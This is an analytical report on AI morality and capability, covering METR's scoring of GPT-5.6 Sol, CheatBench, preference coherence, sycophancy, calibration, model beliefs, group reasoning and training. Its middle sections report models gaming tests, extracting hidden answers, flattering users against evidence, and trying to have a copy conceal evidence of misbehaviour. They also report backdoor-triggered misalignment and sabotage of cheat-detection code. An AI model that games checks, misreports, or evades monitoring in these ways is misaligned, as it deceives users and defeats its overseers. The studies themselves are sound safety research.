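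A more abstract argument that a superintelligence would be moral combines moral realism with internalism. Moral realists think that there are moral facts, which a superintelligence would presumably discover. If internalists are also right that moral judgements motivate by themselves, a superintelligence that discovered that killing people is wrong would be motivated not to kill them. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, rejects this argument because he thinks it rests on a misunderstanding of what internalism implies.

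An analogy shows the difficulty. Suppose nobody counts as a fan of a football club unless she is pleased when it wins. Then a well-informed person who isn't pleased isn't a fan, but it doesn't follow that anyone who learns enough about the club will be pleased when it wins. Likewise, if nobody makes a real moral judgement without being moved by it, an unmoved machine doesn't make real moral judgements. It could still know which acts hurt people and which acts people call wrong, much as Levy thinks psychopaths do.

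Even a real moral judgement might not motivate the machine enough to act on it. A man who thinks eating meat is wrong may feel guilty and order the steak anyway.

This reflects an older dispute about belief and desire. Followers of David Hume think that people should change their beliefs to fit the world, but change the world to fit their desires (Oxford University Press blog, 2015). On this view, a shortage of paperclips can't show that the machine is wrong to want more of them. Kant, by contrast, thought that more rational beings would understand morality better and be more motivated to follow it.

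Bostrom says his thesis doesn't depend on Hume being right about motivation. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a machine might have a desire for paperclips strong enough to outweigh them. His thesis is also compatible with the existence of moral facts, but he has to assume that intelligence, in his sense, doesn't by itself guarantee a moral motive strong enough to outweigh such a desire.

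Someone who thinks every superintelligence must be moral has to assume much more. They must assume that there are moral facts, or requirements of reason like those Kant believed in, that any such being would recognise whatever it started out wanting, and that recognising them would move it to act more strongly than any other motive. The most promising support for this is probably the idea that nobody can fully understand what pain is like without seeing a reason to prevent it. If so, an indifferent machine would lack some knowledge about pain. But it could still predict exactly when people would scream, and it isn't clear that it would be any worse at unrelated subjects such as chemistry.

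## Language models compared on ability, consistency, accuracy and conduct

Researchers can already check whether capable language models keep to the rules of a task. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the ability of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. Its estimate was about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded the runs with cheating, and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR doesn't regard any of these figures as robust.

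### Three scores for one model

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that length means the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave GPT-5.6 more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR then fits a curve of success rate against task length and finds the length at which success falls to 50%. If a model seems to succeed at most of the longest tasks, the curve reaches 50% at a length beyond those tested, so the figure of 270 hours is an extrapolation.

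METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task disallows. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about the tests its work had to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

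Suppose a model attempts a task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if we count cheating as failure, 50 per cent if we exclude the four cheating runs, and 70 per cent if we count cheating as success.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. This makes sense if following the rules is part of doing the task. A chess player who slides a rook diagonally to trap the king hasn't won. But he might have been able to win legally, so his illegal move is weak evidence of how good he is. Similarly, counting cheating as failure can underestimate what a model could do if it didn't cheat.

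Counting cheating as success makes sense only if passing the test is all that matters. People usually want software that works, but a program can pass because the model has seen the answers and still be useless to them.

Discarding the runs in which the model cheated assumes that they would otherwise have turned out like the rest, which is wrong if it cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't do. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The interval around the 71-hour estimate runs from 13 hours to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

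The usual rule seems best for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, but none of the three rules measures ability alone. To do that, METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks. METR (2026) did some of this in January, when it changed or removed some tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

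METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other test results from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

### Cheating and ability in different models

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, compares models on CheatBench, a test that tracks shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives a cheating rate of 11 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 39 per cent for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 per cent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 per cent for Grok.

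IT Brew also reports that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic now do passable work on about a fifth of a set of freelance jobs, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent a year earlier. Anthropic makes some of the most able models as well as the one with the lowest cheating rate, so high ability doesn't seem to require cheating. The case of GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that ability doesn't guarantee honest work either.

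Mantas Mazeika, who helped create CheatBench, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes keep a model from cheating. METR also thinks that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. If one sentence is enough to stop a model from cheating, the model was already able to follow the rules, so its cheating came from a propensity rather than a lack of skill.

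A model with a low rate of detected cheating might have learned to hide it. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that such conduct was easy to see, since worse conduct would probably have been noticed too. METR would worry more if a later model looked much better behaved and nobody could tell whether it had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

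### Preferences that grow more coherent

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report the most optimistic results on consistency in *Utility Engineering*. They asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

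A model's preferences form a cycle if it prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, as Davidson's tenant did with her three houses. Two of the eight possible patterns for any three outcomes are cycles, so a model that chose by tossing a coin would produce cycles 25 per cent of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a single scale of value could account for a model's choices. They gave each outcome x a utility with an average μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and assumed that the probability of choosing x over y is

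P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

The function Φ, from the normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Φ(0) is 50 per cent and Φ(1) is about 84 per cent. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a goldfish 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the result is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 84 per cent of the time. Utilities calculated from some of a model's choices predicted its other choices, more accurately for larger models.

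A lack of cycles is weak evidence that a model has values, because a model that always preferred the longer description would also have no cycles. Better evidence comes from questions that the models could answer in their own words, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far more often than chance would produce if there are many paintings, but the utilities still leave many choices unexplained.

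The method also hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always picked the first option would reverse its preference whenever the order changed, but averaging over both orders would make it look indifferent.

Coherence alone doesn't determine whether a model's preferences are good. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the same model may deny favouring any country's people when asked directly, so its choices can be fairly coherent and still conflict with what it says about them. However, larger models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force.

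### Errors that grow more random

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) had conjectured the opposite trend, that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the "hot mess theory of intelligence". He reasoned that pursuing only one well-defined goal is a very strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He supported the conjecture with a survey in which some people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence. These rankings are weak evidence, though, because people may notice contradictions more in intelligent humans than in simple animals.

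In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in language models' mistakes. They split error into squared bias and variance, as in the thermometer example. If a model always picks the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, its error is all bias, but if it keeps switching between answers, much of its error is variance. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

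For example, when it was 2 °C, the person who halved her thermometer readings had a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, so her error-incoherence was 50 per cent. At 10 °C, her squared bias was 25 and her variance was still 1, so her error-incoherence was about 4 per cent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the openly available Qwen3. The tests included hard science questions, general knowledge, programming and questions about safety. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, and for programming they recorded which checks each attempt passed.

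When models reasoned for longer or took more steps, more of their error came from variance. Harder questions often lead to longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate, but their errors were more random. In one example, Sonnet 4 answered a question about being disconnected differently nearly every time.

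The effect of size was mixed. As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less random. On the hardest questions, the share of random error stayed the same or rose, though Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger of these models got closer to that point, but their bias (consistent error) fell much faster than their variance (random error), so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

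An online critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that error-incoherence measures only what share of the error comes from variance. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of a millionth would score as almost perfectly incoherent even though it would hardly ever go wrong, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would score as perfectly coherent. The thermometer example has the same problem, since the woman's reports scatter equally on the warm and cold days and her error-incoherence changes only because her bias does.

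This is a serious objection to the results about size, since a larger share of random error may just mean that the bias has shrunk. It is a weaker objection to the comparison of long and short answers to the same question. Their accuracy was similar, so the difference is unlikely to come only from a smaller total error.

The two studies mostly measure different things, despite their apparent conflict. Mazeika and colleagues average a model's repeated choices and check whether the averages are consistent with one another, while Hägele and colleagues measure how much repeated answers differ. Averaging can hide those differences: when Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A model could therefore have a stable order of preferences on average and still act erratically in a single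 long task.

Together, though, the studies count against Sohl-Dickstein's general conjecture that more intelligent systems are less coherent. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive across variations of the same comparison, and Hägele and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent on easy questions. Neither study tests logical consistency directly, because they examine preferences and wrong answers rather than whether a model's beliefs could all be true together.

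### Agreeing with the user

A model can also be consistent in a way that leads it away from the facts. A sycophantic model, for example, agrees with the user against the evidence. This is almost the reverse of myside bias, in which people favour their own opinions.

In 2025 Aaron Fanous and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro questions about mathematics and medicine, then objected to their answers. The models changed their answers in about 58 per cent of cases. The new answer was correct in about 44 per cent of all cases and incorrect in about 15 per cent. A model that corrects a mistake after a sound objection may be responding to evidence, so I think the 15 per cent figure is the better measure of sycophancy.

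Later that year, OpenAI reported that in its own test of GPT-5, the rate of sycophantic answers to questions meant to provoke them had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. All of these models now have successors, but the 2026 experiment by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla suggests that sycophancy persists.

These models had often answered correctly before anyone objected, so the problem wasn't a lack of knowledge. Like the professor who wished that intelligence weren't heritable, they gave weight to something other than the evidence. They were still useful in medicine and mathematics, but a doctor who used one to check her own diagnosis would have good reason to worry.

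### Knowing when to say "I don't know"

A model may be far too confident even when nobody pressures it. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent incorrectly, and declined to answer 52 per cent.

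The older model had a slightly higher share of correct answers, which is the usual measure. But only about 24 per cent of the answers it gave were right (24 out of 99), compared with about 46 per cent (22 out of 48) for the newer model. The newer model would clearly be better for someone who wanted to avoid false beliefs, although more than half of its answers were still wrong.

Declining to answer is only a rough sign that a model's confidence is well calibrated. Experiments by Hägele and colleagues provide indirect evidence about calibration. They asked the leading models how likely each possible answer was to be correct. A model that found two answers equally likely could have given each 50 per cent every time, so its variance would have been zero however hard the question was. If a model instead gives an answer 90 per cent on one attempt and 20 per cent on the next, at least one of these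 estimates must be poor. The large share of random error on hard questions therefore suggests that the models' confidence was less reliable where people needed it most.

### Whether the models have beliefs

So far I have followed common usage in describing models as confident or as agreeing with people, but this doesn't show that they believe anything. One way to find out whether they do is to look inside a model for something that functions as a belief. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four criteria for this in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024).

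Researchers usually begin by training a simple program, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true sentence or a false one. The accuracy criterion requires the pattern the probe detects to match the truth on subjects we expect the model to know well. Meeting this criterion isn't enough, because the probe might have picked up something else that correlates with truth, such as how often people write similar sentences.

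Coherence requires the pattern to respect logical relations. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 95 per cent, it should give "Paris is not in France" about 5 per cent. In 2023 Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes which worked well on ordinary sentences often failed when the sentences included the word "not". But coherence isn't enough either, since Levinstein and Herrmann expect many structures inside a model to be roughly coherent without being beliefs.

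The uniformity criterion requires the same pattern to represent truth across different subjects, such as chemistry and geography. If a model met it, researchers could use what they learned in one subject to find the model's beliefs in another. The last criterion, use, requires the model to rely on the pattern when it produces its answers. Researchers can test this by altering the pattern and checking whether the answers change as they should.

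Coherence and uniformity come in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be partly uniform. Two of their four criteria, accuracy and coherence, are close to the capacities this report is about. A system needs some of each to qualify, but neither has to be perfect. None of the four criteria concerns ethical conduct.

Mazeika and colleagues used probes to predict a model's utilities, which represent its preferences, from its internal activity. The predictions were more accurate for larger models. This is a reason to think the models represent something like value, but finding information in a system doesn't show that the system uses it. For example, a doctor can estimate a man's age from an X-ray of his hand, although the hand doesn't use that information.

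Interpretationists think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of what it does, so we don't need to look inside it. Davidson's account of charity helped inspire this view. Smolin and Wilder's experiment is the kind of evidence interpretationists want, because a single degree of belief predicted many of a capable model's answers. The utilities that predicted other choices are similar evidence about desires.

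Sycophancy can make it hard to tell what a model believes. If a model says that a drug is safe and then, under pressure, that it is dangerous, an interpretationist can say that it still believes the drug is safe but wants to please the user, much as people flatter their bosses without changing their minds. If this is right, the model should return to its first answer when the user says that he was only testing it and wants the truth, even without new evidence about the drug. If it agrees with whatever was said last, there is less reason to attribute a stable belief to it.

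The best-known objection to interpretationism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. He imagined a machine that finds every reply in an enormous table of sensible conversations. It would talk like an intelligent person, but it seems to understand nothing. If Block is right, behaviour isn't enough for a mind, and critics have a good reason to ask for the kind of internal evidence that Herrmann and Levinstein describe. The thought experiment doesn't show that language models have no beliefs, because they don't work by looking up whole conversations.

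Another worry is that a language model can play almost any character. It will defend a flat earth if asked, and Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested in 2023 that even its ordinary helpful manner is best understood as role play. But an actor who plays a madman still has beliefs of his own, such as where the stage ends. To find out whether a model does too, researchers would have to look for something that stays the same whichever character it plays. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a different argument, that models lack the intentions needed for meaningful speech. Even if they are right, showing that nothing inside the models counts as a belief would take a further argument.

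I am inclined to think that the most capable models have something like beliefs on many topics, mainly because the beliefs we attribute to them from some answers help us predict others. That judgement depends on a view close to interpretationism. Someone who requires all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria could reasonably wait for better evidence on two of them, uniformity and use.

### If the models believe nothing

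If language models have no beliefs, their contradictory outputs are no more evidence of inconsistent beliefs than two calculators that display different answers. In that case, experiments on these contradictions can't show how much inconsistency a mind can survive.

Even if language models have no beliefs, the same experiments would bear on general intelligence, which we defined by competence, not belief. They would make it harder to argue that general intelligence needs consistent beliefs, since systems without beliefs would be writing software and answering medical questions. The models' sycophancy would still count as a failure to follow the evidence, because we can compare their answers with the facts without deciding whether the models believe them.

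Cheating is harder to classify. METR's definition covers any strategy that a task disallows, whether or not the model knows it is breaking a rule. A system without beliefs or desires could cheat in this sense, but we might not want to call its conduct unethical. It would still lack ethical conduct, as a thermostat does, so it could be used to test whether broad competence depends on ethical conduct.

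These models have large gaps in ability, such as GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories, but most of the gaps have no obvious connection with honesty. A model with better long-term memory would do better on long projects, but it could also cheat more easily because it would remember where it had found an answer key. The gaps therefore give little reason to think that a generally intelligent system would stop cheating.

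## How these capacities are learned without a guarantee

People learn to reason partly by arguing with one another. They learn facts from examples, and they learn good conduct partly from reward and correction. Developers train language models in similar ways. These methods often work well, but each can fail even when applied correctly.

### Solving a logic puzzle in a group

The psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle in 1966 using four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and people must decide which ones to turn over to find out whether every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is the E and the 7, but many people choose the E and the 4. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. The task tests whether people look for facts that would contradict a claim.

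In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the task to 143 undergraduates. Thirty-two worked alone, and the rest worked in 20 groups of five or six. Nine per cent of the individuals solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups.

Some groups may have found an answer that none of their members would have found alone. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle, the chance that a group of five includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.91^5, or about 38 per cent, and for a group of six it is about 43 per cent. If groups succeeded only when one member knew the answer and told the others, fewer than half of them should have succeeded, even if every solver had persuaded everyone else.

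However, 9 per cent of 32 is only three people, so the true rate could easily be higher. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso, 2024) mentions a later study in which 20 per cent of individuals and 63 per cent of groups solved the task. If 20 per cent of Moshman and Geil's students could have solved it, a group of five would have had a 67 per cent chance of including a solver, and their result would be much less surprising. It would still show that people who were wrong usually gave way to someone who was right.

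Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, explain such results by the theory mentioned earlier, that reasoning is for arguing. Mercier later stressed that people are better at evaluating one another's arguments than at producing their own. Someone who works alone mostly produces reasons for her first idea, whereas people who disagree spend more time evaluating each other's reasons. A student who wants to turn over the 4 may never ask herself what she could learn from it, but someone who prefers the 7 will ask her.

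### When groups make things worse

This explanation suggests that discussion should help much less when everyone already agrees. Massolo and colleagues asked Argentinian students, alone or in groups of three to five, whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. One argument said that no writers are actresses and some famous women are actresses, so some writers aren't famous women. The conclusion is believable but doesn't follow, since every writer could be a famous woman who isn't an actress. On two arguments of this type, individuals got 1.22 right on average and groups got 0.99. Groups did better than individuals on valid arguments, including ones with absurd conclusions, such as that some wolves fly.

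The students probably all believed that some writers aren't famous women, so nobody had a reason to attack the argument. That fits Mercier and Sperber's theory, but the theory would be too easy to defend if its supporters cited disagreement whenever groups did well and agreement whenever they did badly. A better test would give the same arguments to groups that disagree about the conclusion and groups that don't. Massolo and Traversi come close to this in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types*, which uses arguments about abortion. Groups again did better than individuals overall, but a majority opinion predicted their answers better than the presence of one member who was right. In that study, 92 per cent of the students were on the same side of the abortion issue, so few groups can have been evenly divided.

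Recent evidence from the card task itself is also less encouraging than the 1998 result. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 500 online chats in which small groups discussed the task. In 63.8 per cent of the groups, members' final answers were better on average than their initial ones. But in 47.8 per cent, the average final answer was worse than the best initial answer. In 96 groups, exactly one member was right at the start, and about two thirds of these groups ended below that member's score.

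This is a strict standard, because a group that starts with one perfect answer falls short if any member finishes with a wrong one. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, examined 100 of the same groups and found that about a fifth of the participants never posted a message. A silent member who keeps a wrong first answer lowers the group's average, but that doesn't show that arguments fail to persuade people who take part. Still, only 11 of the 100 groups agreed on the right cards, and 13 agreed on wrong ones.

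Shao also had language models replay these discussions, with one model for each participant, starting from that person's first answer. In the 45 groups where every human had posted, 51 per cent of the human discussions ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the models' discussions in chat mode and 96 per cent in reasoning mode. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the models couldn't just recall the famous answer. In reasoning mode, 74 per cent of the groups then agreed on wrong cards. A developer who has several copies of a model check one another's work therefore can't treat their agreement as strong evidence that the work is right.

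### What deduction can't repair

Even flawless deduction doesn't make an inconsistent person consistent. Take again the woman who believes that all mammals have hair, that whales are mammals and that whales have no hair. If she reasons correctly from her first two beliefs, she concludes that whales have hair. She then has four beliefs that still conflict, and she has to give one up to become consistent.

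Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2022), in *Abstract rationality*, prove a general version of this point. They follow the philosopher John Broome, who takes reasoning to be the forming of a new attitude, such as a belief, preference or intention, from attitudes one already has. They start from any theory that counts some sets of attitudes as rational and others as irrational, and define three properties:

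- A set of attitudes is consistent if it is rational or could become rational through the addition of further attitudes.
- It is complete if it is rational or could become rational through the removal of some attitudes.
- It is closed if it contains everything that follows from it, meaning every attitude that belongs to all the rational sets that include it.

Suppose that rationality requires a person to prefer tea, prefer coffee or be indifferent. Someone with no view is consistent but incomplete, while someone who prefers each drink to the other is complete but inconsistent.

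Dietrich and colleagues show that reasoning can always make a person's attitudes closed without making consistent attitudes inconsistent. But no system of reasoning rules can make every inconsistent set of attitudes consistent, because reasoning in Broome's sense only adds attitudes. There is also no system that can always make attitudes complete without sometimes making consistent ones inconsistent. The exceptions are trivial, such as a theory on which every combination of attitudes is consistent.

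The tea drinker example shows why completeness is a problem. A rule of preferring tea would give a preference to someone who had none. But on Broome's account, a rule can start only from attitudes a person has, so it can't be limited to people who lack a preference. It would also apply to someone who already prefers coffee, and would give her contradictory preferences.

The positive result about closure is less helpful for someone whose attitudes are already inconsistent. No rational set includes her attitudes, so by the definition every possible attitude follows from them. She could become closed only by acquiring all the attitudes that follow, including obviously false beliefs.

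The philosopher Daniel Drucker objects that reasoning can remove attitudes too. If an argument convinces a man that it isn't raining, he stops believing that it is. Dietrich and colleagues would say that his reasoning produced the new belief and an automatic process removed the old one. The disagreement is partly about what to call reasoning, and Dietrich and colleagues accept that such processes can make people more consistent. But even on Drucker's view, the woman can't work out by logic alone which of her beliefs about whales to drop. She needs evidence to choose correctly, because she could also become consistent by deciding that some mammals have no hair.

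### How many examples are enough

How much evidence a learner needs depends on what it already assumes. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a way to study this mathematically, which researchers now call "probably approximately correct" learning. In a simple version, the learner starts with a finite set H of possible rules and picks one that fits every example it has seen. It will probably have a good rule if the number of examples, m, satisfies

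m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of rules, ln is the natural logarithm, ε is the highest error rate we will accept, and δ is the highest acceptable chance of ending up with a rule whose error rate is above ε.

Suppose mushrooms differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether they are red or spotted. A forager assumes that a mushroom is poisonous exactly when it has every feature on some list, but she doesn't know which list. Each feature is either on the list or not, so there are 2^20 possible lists, or about a million. If she wants a 99 per cent chance of finding a rule that is wrong about at most 5 per cent of mushrooms, she needs (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05 examples, or 370 after rounding up.

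This works because a bad rule is unlikely to fit many examples. If a rule is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time, its chance of fitting a random example is below 0.95, and its chance of fitting 370 independent examples is below 0.95^370, or about 6 in a billion. With about a million rules, the chance that any bad one fits all 370 examples is at most about 0.6 per cent.

The forager needs only 46 more examples to reduce her chance of failure from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but she needs to double the total number of examples to halve her error rate. In this formula, no finite number of examples reduces both the chance of failure and the error rate to zero.

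The calculation also assumes that the right rule is in her set. If mushrooms are poisonous when they are red or spotted, rather than red and spotted, no list of required features will be right. She could avoid this risk by giving up the inductive bias described earlier and allowing every possible division of the million kinds into edible and poisonous. But by the same formula, she would then need about 14.5 million examples, far more than there are kinds of mushroom.

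Finally, future mushrooms have to resemble past ones. If she learned her rule in a Finnish forest and moves to Japan, she can't use the calculation to estimate how often she will be wrong there. She could collect new examples in Japan, but she can't tell from the old ones whether she needs to.

### Why models guess

The forager could also leave alone a mushroom they were unsure about. Language models can likewise decline to answer, but they so often guess instead. Adam Kalai and colleagues explain the reason in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025).

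Part of the explanation lies in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Some facts follow no pattern it could learn. For example, knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help it work out another person's. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. These errors aren't inevitable, because the model could say that it doesn't know.

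The other part is how developers score models afterwards. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 60 per cent sure therefore has an expected score of 0.6 if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering gives a higher expected score even if the model is only 1 per cent sure, just as a student does better by guessing on a multiple-choice test that doesn't penalise wrong answers.

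Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses 3 points. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score is p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points, which is positive only if p is above 75 per cent. Kalai and colleagues recommend including such a confidence threshold for answering in a test's instructions.

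The ranking of the two OpenAI models discussed in the last section depends on the scoring. On the usual measure, the older one wins by 24 points to 22. With a 3-point penalty for each mistake, the older model scores −201 because it made 75 mistakes, and the newer one scores −56 because it made 26. Such a penalty can discourage bad guesses, but it can't supply missing knowledge, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both models with a score of zero.

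It also does not correct a model's confidence. If a model is right only 60 per cent of the time when it seems 80 per cent sure, it will keep answering and losing points. Training can use those losses to improve its calibration, but only on questions whose answers the graders know, and the improvement carries over reliably only to similar questions.

### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Training can also change a model's conduct in ways its trainers never intended. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to requests for code with code that contained security flaws, and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave answers they called misaligned about 20 per cent of the time. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave a bored user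 dangerous advice. The original model almost never gave such answers. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

The flawed code wasn't enough to cause this. In another version of the experiment, the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on these examples behaved normally elsewhere. So the first model seems to have learned from the apparent deceit as well as the code, perhaps to imitate the sort of person who would secretly sabotage a user's program.

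Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave misaligned answers to other questions, but hardly ever without the trigger. A tester who didn't know about the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong.

Later in 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI traced much of the effect in GPT-4o to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters. They also restored normal behaviour with further training on a few hundred good examples.

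In these experiments, the researchers chose the bad examples deliberately. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a case closer to ordinary training, where a model was rewarded for passing programming tests and learned to cheat on them. They had first given it documents describing ways to cheat, so the setting wasn't entirely natural. The model also began to misbehave in other ways. In one test, it tried 12 per cent of the time to sabotage code for detecting such cheating. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated but misbehaved much less elsewhere. This resembles the result with the computer security class.

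These experiments give some reason for optimism, because the effects of good training can spread as well as those of bad training. If each kind of misconduct were a separate habit, a few hundred examples could hardly have corrected so many at once. But the trainers didn't choose how far the effect would spread, and Betley and colleagues had not expected it. The examples of flawed code fit both a model that wrote bad code but was otherwise helpful and one that was hostile in general.

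### Training misconduct away

Developers can train directly against many known kinds of misconduct. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to do this for ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and the exploitation of flawed tests. Five copies worked on each problem for up to two days, proposing training methods, trying each on a small model for about half an hour, and comparing scores before trying again.

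Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. If a model was honest in 40 per cent of cases before training and 70 per cent afterwards, the method had closed half of the gap. They combined the results of several tests by taking a geometric mean, which for two tests is the square root of the product. Closing 80 per cent of the gap on one test and 20 per cent on another counts as 40 per cent. Closing none of it on one test brings the whole score to zero, which discourages methods that work on only one test.

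According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26 to 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the problem. They also improved results on tests that the automated researchers had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the small models learned more than how to pass particular tests. When the automated researchers used only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

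In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples closed 65 per cent of the gap in simulated conversations. Anthropic's full training, which produced the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 per cent, still leaving more than a quarter of the gap.

The first version of the report was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", which fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues could work only on failures that someone already knew how to measure, and they didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Such a test matters because training on programming alone can teach a model to cheat, as MacDiarmid and colleagues show.

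Chen and colleagues also warn that correcting one failure can worsen another. For example, training a model to behave more consistently can reinforce its existing bad tendencies. The automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. A monitoring system caught these cases, but Chen and colleagues note that the automated researchers did little to avoid detection.

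A developer might also train a model to stay within its authorised limits, then find in internal tests that it doesn't do so reliably. If the developer cancelled the release as a result, the tests would have helped keep an unreliable model out of use. The failure would show that this training was insufficient, not that better training would have failed too.

Passing such tests would be weaker evidence than failing them. A model that misbehaves in 1 per cent of tasks has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 randomly chosen tasks without misbehaving, since 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If a model did complete them all, the testers could be fairly confident that its true rate was below 1 per cent, but even half that rate would mean 5,000 incidents over a million tasks. They would also have to assume that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as in tests, and the model with the hidden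 trigger did not.

### Computation, evidence and the training signal

Each capacity lacks a guarantee for a different reason. Consistency is limited mainly by computation. A person needs only her own beliefs to find the contradictions among them, but checking them all could take longer than the age of the universe, as the earlier example of 100 propositions showed. With unlimited time, she could find every conflict and drop beliefs until none was left.

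A forager who has tried only five mushrooms has too little evidence to judge others accurately, even with unlimited time to think. She needs more examples from the places where she will pick mushrooms. Even then, she has to assume that next year's mushrooms will be like this year's.

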